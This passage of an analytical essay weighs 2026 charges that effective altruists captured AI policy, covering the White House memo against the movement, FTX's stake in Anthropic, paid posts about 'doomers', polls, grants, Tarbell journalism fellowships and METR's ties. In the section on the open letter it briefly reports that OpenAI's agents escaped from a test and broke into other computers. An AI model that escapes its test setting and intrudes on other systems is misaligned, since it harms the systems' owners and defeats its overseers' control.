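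Effective altruists were a convenient target for the administration, which wanted to prevent regulation that might help China or frighten investors. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump’s AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. Attacking a small group of young, mostly left-wing graduates was easier than arguing with the heads of the largest AI companies, who were giving much the same warnings about AI.

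### "The Anthropic knot"

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI “doomerism”* (2026) that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The memo described the movement as a cultish fringe that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

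These phrases are hostile, but they refer to things many effective altruists believe. Many think a child in Malawi matters as much as one in Michigan, some worry about the suffering of shrimp, and longtermists care about people who do not exist yet. An American voter may dislike all of these views, but the memo's list of unpopular opinions is not evidence that the people who hold them secretly control AI companies.

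The memo also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network. It noted that Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, had once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot". This connection is stronger than the one OpenAI's lawyer drew from Toner to Anthropic, because it doesn't go through a former employee.

But the memo exaggerated Dario Amodei's role in effective altruism by placing him at its founding. Others started the movement in Oxford, and his documented role, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, came later and was narrower.

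According to Curi and Caputo, the memo's complaints ranged from abortion and veganism to rights for "digital minds", but it did not tie these directly to Amodei. It did not link them to Bankman-Fried either, and seems to have mentioned him because readers would recognize his name.

Other reasons for the hostility had little to do with philosophy. People close to the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and former Biden officials. Months earlier, when the company's staff asked whether Amodei could meet the president, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird", one of them said. One source called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation". The administration disliked Amodei's politics and manner, and might have attacked him even without his family tie to effective altruism.

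### The return of FTX's investment

Conservative commentators drew attention to Anthropic's financial ties to Bankman-Fried. On 16 September the radio host Hugh Hewitt shared an article that he said had "killed Anthropic's credibility in ten minutes of reading". The next day a group called the Innovation Council reminded its followers that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022. It quoted a claim that Amodei was copying Bankman-Fried's tactics "in order to achieve regulatory monopoly".

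Both posts appear in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), an opinion piece for the conservative site HotAir. Strom argued that Bankman-Fried had asked Congress to regulate cryptocurrency much as AI executives were now asking it to regulate AI, and that the similarity was no accident because "it is largely the same group of people". He called the groups that favored AI safety rules a "clan" whose independence was "entirely made up".

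Bankman-Fried's companies invested early in Anthropic, but Strom was wrong to describe their money as much of its "original funding", because Anthropic had raised money before they invested. The shares had new owners by 2024, so Bankman-Fried could not profit from any law Anthropic supported in 2026.

The comparison between the two lobbying campaigns has a little more merit. Both men ran companies in a new industry and asked for rules that their own companies could accept, and lawmakers should be wary when anyone does that. But the crime at FTX was taking customers' deposits. Many executives who have never heard of Bankman-Fried lobby Congress the same way he did, and doing so doesn't imply that they have stolen anything.

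Altman's firing from OpenAI was much less useful to the campaign. Hegseth's post in February did not mention it, nor did Roytburg's report of Sacks's charges in 2025. Scribner mentioned Bankman-Fried's conviction and even Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, but not the attempt to remove Altman. In 2023, writers had treated that attempt as the clearest sign of the movement's power over AI companies.

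The administration's choice of Anthropic as its target probably explains the difference. FTX had invested in Anthropic, whereas Altman's firing involved the company only through a few brief merger talks. By September 2026 it was also awkward for the administration to portray Altman as a victim, since he was among the executives asking for a slowdown.

### Paid posts about "doomers"

In November, Model Republic's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found signs that some of the criticism of AI safety advocates was paid for. It identified more than 80 people on X who had probably received money, over more than a year, to promote articles favorable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts included no disclosure of payment.

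One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other posts had connections to Innovation Council Action, which the article linked to one of Trump's AI advisers. Strom had reproduced a post about Bankman-Fried from the Innovation Council, whose name is very similar.

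Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, inferred most of the payments from patterns in the posts. Even so, undisclosed payments to individual commentators would be much closer to Sacks's idea of manufactured opinion than Open Philanthropy's publicly disclosed grants are. Such payments would not show that most people who attack effective altruism are insincere, just as the grants do not show that most people who fear AI are insincere.

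### Are the Amodeis effective altruists?

Daniela Amodei, who leads Anthropic with her brother Dario, said of effective altruism in a 2025 Wired interview, "I don't identify with that terminology." Dario has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps write the principles it gives Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo describe these statements as part of Anthropic's effort to distance itself from the movement.

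Critics respond by pointing to the company's history, including the ties to effective altruism that Time magazine found among its early staff and funders, and the house Dario Amodei once shared with Karnofsky. The company can reasonably say that its leaders do not call themselves effective altruists, but given this history, its suggestion that the movement had little to do with the company is less convincing.

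The denials also resemble OpenAI's 2023 statement that none of its directors were effective altruists, but they are narrower, and so easier to defend, because the Amodeis were describing their own beliefs. "Effective altruist" has no official definition, and a person may share the movement's worry about AI while rejecting its views on animals, charity or distant generations. Daniela Amodei's view of the term is little help in judging whether Anthropic's policies are dangerous.

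The label matters to Anthropic's business. The company was preparing a public share offering that investors expected to set a record, and Curi and Caputo reported that the attacks worried those investors. This gave Anthropic's leaders a reason to keep their distance from an unpopular movement, whatever they privately thought of it.

### Did the campaign work?

The polls from that autumn look bad for the administration if it hoped to make Americans less afraid of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Our World in Data, a research site that compared several surveys in November, reports an even higher figure from a September Quinnipiac poll. In October, AP-NORC, the Associated Press and University of Chicago polling center, published a third poll on the speed of AI development.

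| Poll | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported 23 September 2026 | How large a risk there is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly |

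A person can be "somewhat concerned" about a disaster that he thinks very unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of Americans expect AI to threaten human survival. AP-NORC's question did not mention extinction, and people may want slower progress because they fear for their jobs. The three polls asked different things, so comparing their results wouldn't show whether opinion rose or fell.

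Anti-AI sentiment may have grown since the campaign began, as Forlini suggested, but a single result of 63% cannot show growth, and none of these polls separates the campaign's effect from other causes. In the same weeks, Americans were hearing that AI agents had hacked real companies and that the people building AI wanted to slow down. Suppose this news alone would have raised the share of worried people from 60% to 75%, but the attacks on effective altruism held it to 70%. The polls would then have shown a rise even though the campaign had worked.

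To measure the effect, a pollster would have to show the administration's posts to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then ask both groups the same questions. It would also help to ask whether they know what effective altruism is. Few Americans knew of the movement before FTX fell, so many people who saw "Americanism, not effective altruism" may not have known what they were being asked to reject.

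In AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, three weeks after a Republican president had called the fears a hoax. The campaign had evidently not persuaded most Republicans to relax about AI, though it may have persuaded some of them to distrust Anthropic. The polls also weaken Adelstein's point from the previous November that ordinary people did not share the billionaires' worries about extinction, since by September many people told pollsters that they did.

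### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The administration had adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. The commitments were voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

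The administration had been moving in this direction since the spring. In May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models for review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center had been called the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it the year before, while Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* said the arrangement looked "awfully similar" to Biden's.

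Officials may have disagreed, since Lutnick's department was working on the reviews while Michael's was attacking the movement. They may have wanted to keep safety rules voluntary and under their own control, which is compatible with attacking people who want Congress or the states to write them. Or the summer's hacking incidents may have worried the White House more than Trump admitted publicly. Whatever the reason, the administration did not reject every precaution that effective altruists favored.

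SB 1047, the California bill that opponents had dismissed as effective altruists "doing EA things", included outside audits. The Trump administration openly despised the movement but now wanted such audits too, so supporting them is poor evidence that a politician or executive is an effective altruist. Anthropic was one of the six companies that agreed to the December deadline, and the Pentagon still listed it as a supply chain risk.

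## Which parts of the charge does the evidence support?

During the Trump administration's campaign in the autumn of 2026, conservative newspapers and activists published several investigations of effective altruism's money and people. Critics on the left and within AI safety added their own complaints. Together with the earlier evidence, this material supports the claims about money and placement well. The claims about concealment and private gain fit a few important cases. There is much less evidence that people with ties to the movement share one plan, and even less that they control AI companies or governments.

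### Money

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that AI safety organizations such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research at about $50 million, so the Redwood grant equaled nearly three-quarters of that amount.

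In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the usual reply that global health had for many years received "much more money than AI". That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the claim about money, because the AI safety field is so small. A better reply is that AI companies and governments also employ safety researchers. The claim is therefore true of independent AI safety groups, but less clearly true of the field as a whole.

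Critics often exaggerate the sums. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, reported that a network centered on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post used these figures to argue that "doomers" were spending a fortune, which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive. By the Bull Moose Project's own count, only $611 million, about 10% of the $5.9 billion, went to political candidates, groups that do not name their donors, and AI safety organizations. Almost all the candidates were Democrats, and Moskovitz, one of the party's biggest donors, presumably had reasons besides AI for supporting them.

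A fair comparison with the industry would set Coefficient's AI policy grants against AI companies' spending on lobbying in the same years. Without a reliable total for those grants, the nearest substitute is the sum of its grants to three of the best-known policy organizations it has funded.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to the Georgetown technology policy center | Nearly $100 million | 2019–2023 | The Daily Beast |
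| Open Philanthropy to RAND, for work on advanced AI | $16 million | 2023 | Cruz's letter |
| Good Ventures to Horizon | $11.8 million | 2022–2024 | Grantable |
| Total for the three organizations | About $128 million | 2019–2024 | |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Almost $69 million | 2022 only | Lazzaro |

If the five companies spent $69 million every year from 2019 to 2024, as they did in 2022, their total would be $414 million, a little over three times the grants. Neither figure measures AI policy spending exactly. The grant total leaves out smaller policy groups and other donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, but includes Georgetown's research on subjects other than AI. The lobbying total covers all subjects, including taxes and antitrust, but leaves out OpenAI, Nvidia, trade associations and all lobbying of state governments.

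Election spending looked different in Alex Bores's 2026 race. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him, while the investor Chris Larsen and groups partly funded by Anthropic spent or pledged more than $13.5 million for him. *Anthropic's $20M Political Play* reports that Anthropic also made a $20 million political contribution, but some of it may have paid for the support for Bores, so adding the two could count the same dollars twice. The effective altruist network's side outspent its opponents in this race if Anthropic counts as part of that network, but if Anthropic is classed as an AI company instead, the industry and its investors paid for much of both campaigns.

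The lobbying comparison may also be out of date. Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026. If it spent 4% of that, or $80 million, on AI policy, it would spend more than the five companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

### Placement

People from the network hold influential posts, and some of the most important are now at AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic that November. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude. A few people who decide how a widely used AI system should behave may well have more influence than a dozen fellows in congressional offices.

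The Washington Examiner concentrated on the press. Crozier wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (September 2026) that allies of Anthropic backed organizations that were warning the public about AI. Such articles often target the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to work inside newsrooms for up to two years. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* lists Bloomberg, NBC News, Time and the Guardian among its hosts. A significant part of Tarbell's money has come from Open Philanthropy. A funder of Open Philanthropy who invested early in Anthropic has therefore helped to pay reporters who cover Anthropic, its rivals and the safety groups he also funds. Most newspapers would hesitate to accept a similar arrangement on another subject, such as an oil investor paying their climate reporter.

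Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that Tarbell's fellows and their newsrooms had "complete autonomy". The newspaper's article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, also noted that NBC had told its audience about one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute.

Tarbell's publications are better evidence than its director's assurances. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, is an editorially independent project of the center. Its article *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called the Anthropic chief's policy proposals "timid", which counts against the idea that Tarbell protects Anthropic. But the article criticized Amodei for doing too little about AI's dangers, so it does not count against the broader suspicion that Tarbell's donors want more coverage of those dangers.

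The New York Post claimed in May 2026 that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in major newsrooms. The most prominent example in the version Awesome Capital reproduced as *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) was the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. Klein has written favorably about the movement, but he was already a well-known journalist and didn't need anyone to place him at the Times. A count that includes sympathetic writers is evidence that some of the movement's ideas are popular with journalists, but not that the movement placed those journalists in newsrooms.

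The claim about placement is well supported once such cases are set aside, but the movement is not unusual in this respect. Goldman (2025) made a similar observation about the AI companies in *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*, and Sacks himself went from venture capital to the White House.

### Concealment

The investigations are evidence against the claim that the network hides its ties, because people trying to hide a conspiracy would not usually publish so much of the evidence. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, investigated Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, two nonprofits that had helped organize an open letter about slowing AI development. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) connects Guidelight's Page Hedley to effective altruism through his account on the movement's forum, his talk at its 2016 conference and his LinkedIn profile. It cites federal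 records for the political donations of Hedley's colleague Steven Adler, and Encode's website for the names of Encode's donors.

Critics have a much better case about Moskovitz and Tuna's shares in Anthropic. In early 2025, the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from a sale. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit to the New York Times, according to an excerpt in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which organization gains when Anthropic's share price rises, or whether it funds groups that assess the company. The couple may have good reasons for keeping the name private, but they are concealing the fact that critics most need to know.

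The Amodeis' descriptions of their own past are a milder case. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement in effective altruism to 2008. In 2010 he wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about how to choose between two health charities for a $10,000 donation. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", which seems fair. His sister's 2025 remark that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" is harder to accept, because her wedding website said in 2017 that she and Karnofsky were both excited about it. She may have changed her mind in eight years, as many people did after FTX. Still, Anthropic's leaders seem to have played down a connection that is obvious from old web pages.

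Most of the network's ties are public, so the general claim of concealment is false. The claim is true of the nonprofit that received the couple's shares, and the Amodeis have not been fully open about their past.

### Shared aim

Wang argued more broadly that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-ordered slowdown. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into other computers. Two days later two members of Congress introduced AI bills, and Wang pointed out that both had received donations from Anthropic. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in a post that spread around the world that AI could cause human extinction.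 Wang concluded that people with ties to the movement had used the incident, the letter and the resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win over the public.

The organizers of the letter did coordinate, as the organizers of any open letter must. They had also wanted something like this before July. Twelve days before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". But that essay was public, and nobody has shown that campaigners caused the break-in. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes an outside investigation which estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. A group that has campaigned for years can respond to an event within a week, and its members may know one another and share a donor, without having caused the event.

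Some of the connections Wang drew are weak. He noted that Hedley had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But Hedley held that job in 2024 and 2025, after the fund had closed in 2022. Wang also counted Adler's earlier work for the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although that institute exists to promote technological progress.

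He also overstated the letter's demand. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Some activists thought this was too little. In NonZero Newsletter's *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe*, the writer Robert Wright and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, discussed whether it had been "too small an ask".

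Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made a similar accusation about the resignation. He wrote that Coxon had feared AI long before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the movement's network had helped him attract attention. That may be true, but Goertzel also thought the fear "seems heartfelt", and Coxon left two months before his equity vested, which suggests he was sincere. Fortune (2026) offered another explanation for the attention. By September 2026 there was a public backlash against AI and its data centers for Coxon to draw on, which did not exist when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning in 2023.

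People with ties to the movement have disagreed openly about whether to work at AI companies. Carlsmith joined Anthropic. A year later, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement against it. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the complaint that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself "yet races to build it first". The Center, one of Moskovitz's grantees, was attacking a company he had invested in early. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has also argued that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity.

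They disagreed about legislation too. Mowshowitz (2026), who considers Anthropic's safety culture strong but inadequate, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's leaked AI bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so many state laws.

These people share a worry, and some of them work together on particular campaigns. A critic could fairly say that they all want AI companies to be more careful, but that isn't enough to support the charge of capture, since most Americans want the same. There is no good evidence of a common plan, and there is much evidence that people in the supposed network try to defeat one another's plans.

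### Control

Anthropic is the best example for the claim that effective altruists control part of the AI industry. Several of its founders had ties to the movement and still run the company, whose stock market value reached a record $1.5 trillion in November 2026. If the Amodeis count as effective altruists, then effective altruists control one of the world's most powerful AI companies. But "capture" is a strange word for this, because they founded the company themselves.

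Nor does Anthropic do what Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, wants. He once attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. On the day the company went public and raised more than $80 billion, the New York Times published a statement in which he said AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic should "slow down and stop racing". He would not have needed to make this appeal in a newspaper if he controlled the company.

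People with ties to the movement have lost many of the other decisions they fought over. OpenAI's staff and investors brought Altman back within five days, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Bores lost his primary. When a new federal AI bill appeared in 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* said that safety advocates were "not the ones who will decide if this bill lives or dies". House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly also skeptical of the bill.

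The evidence supports the claim that effective altruists have influence, even though they often lose. California and New York have passed AI safety laws, and the Trump administration has asked companies to hire outside auditors. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement was now "really influencing the world". The evidence does not show that the movement controls governments or the industry as a whole. What it shows about Anthropic depends on whether the company's founders count as effective altruists.

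Some critics think the AI industry controls effective altruism, rather than the other way around. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the ...", and that humanists should lead instead. The movement's hopes of new money from Anthropic strengthen this argument. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, about a fourteenth as much. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with its own stock. Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to effective altruism, but a nonprofit that hopes for some of it has a reason not to demand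 that Anthropic stop.

The Center for AI Safety and Moskovitz have both criticized Anthropic, so the money has not silenced everyone. The money has also barely begun to arrive, since many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Williams's fear resembles what Cremer and Kemp said in 2021 about research, and it is more plausible than the fear that effective altruists secretly run the industry. Landau-Taylor went further in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), arguing that people who feared AI had so far only sped it up. One possible example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

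In the broadest criticism from the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite "went all in" on the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth and their wish to rule. Earning to give does offer ambitious people a reason to see a fortune as a moral achievement, and Bankman-Fried benefited from that. But in 2021 Moskovitz, Tuna and the founders of FTX accounted for most of the money that donors meant to give to the movement's causes. If the elite had gone all in, there would have been many more donors of that size. Some of the elite's best-known members, including Sacks and Andreessen, are among the movement's fiercest opponents.

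### Private gain

Anthropic and its donor-shareholders have different interests. The company gains when rules hurt its competitors or keep cheaper products out, though SB 53 burdens Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (August 2026) told Republicans that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about low-priced Chinese models, which threatened their sales. This commercial interest is a good reason to examine any restriction on Chinese AI that either company proposes, but it has little to do with effective altruism, because OpenAI shares it.

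Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, made the strongest accusation about its shareholders in a widely shared post. Bass (2026) wrote that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they made up most of the assets of his foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures funds AI safety groups and journalism, which publicize AI's dangers. Bass described this as "a regulatory capture machine" that creates demand for evaluators and regulation, makes Anthropic look more important, and raises the value of the shares that fund it.

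The $7.7 billion figure is plausible. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in February 2025, so a $500 million stake would have been about 0.83% of the company. That share would be worth $7.7 billion if the company were worth about $925 billion, and $12.5 billion at the $1.5 trillion it reached in November 2026. The actual stake would be somewhat smaller, because new shares dilute old ones. But Bass's claim that Good Ventures holds the stake is unconfirmed, since the couple will not say which nonprofit received it.

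Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal profit from these shares, so the accusation that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves is weak. They may still have influence over how the nonprofit spends the money, and someone who wants to change the world may value that influence more than personal wealth. But Moskovitz is asking for a slowdown that would probably lower Anthropic's value. Anthropic's warnings have not always been good for its business either. It lost government contracts because it refused to drop its limits on Claude's use.

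Bass's main example was Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let METR's staff work inside them with almost the same access as employees. The New York Post responded with *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), which correctly traced the group's origins to leading effective altruists. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, the former housemate of Karnofsky and Amodei. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) added that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests AI well.

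Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", but he describes only an indirect link, through a foundation that owns Anthropic shares and funds organizations that fund METR. A food inspector whose pension fund owns shares in a restaurant chain has a conflict of interest, but a much less serious one than an inspector who receives a monthly check from the chain.

METR's dependence on AI companies for information is a more serious problem. According to MINT Research, METR and Redwood investigated the break-in at Hugging Face for OpenAI, and some of their main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could approve which of its own non-public evidence was included, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In October 2026 Anthropic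 gave six METR employees the access Amodei had proposed. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. An evaluator with no connection to effective altruism would face the same pressure to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access.

A critic would need to compare METR's findings with those of evaluators whose donors hold no Anthropic shares to show that METR favors Anthropic, and nobody seems to have done this. For now, the claim of private gain is true of Anthropic in the ordinary sense that its policies can help its business, but mostly false of Moskovitz and Tuna as individuals. METR and other safety groups have a conflict of interest if their funders hold Anthropic shares, and they should disclose it, but there is no evidence yet that it has changed their findings.

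### The accusers' interests

Many people who make the charge have something to gain. The New York Post's article about the Bull Moose figures quoted the executive director of Build American AI, which has ties to OpenAI's president and to AI investors. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI. Michael attacked the movement while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court.

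This doesn't make them wrong. An opponent has more reason than anyone else to read hundreds of grant records, and what a record contains doesn't depend on who finds it. Musk competes with OpenAI and had obvious reasons to embarrass Altman, but his lawsuit produced sworn testimony that is now some of the best evidence about why the board fired Altman. An accuser's interest matters more when readers have to rely on their judgment, as they do when Bass infers a motive from a chain of grants or the Bull Moose Project decides which donations to count.

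The same caution applies to the people who answer the charge. Robinson has a reason to stress malaria nets, and Crosson has a reason to say that donors never interfere. Berger's statement that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy is more convincing than either argument, because it supports what his critics say about money.
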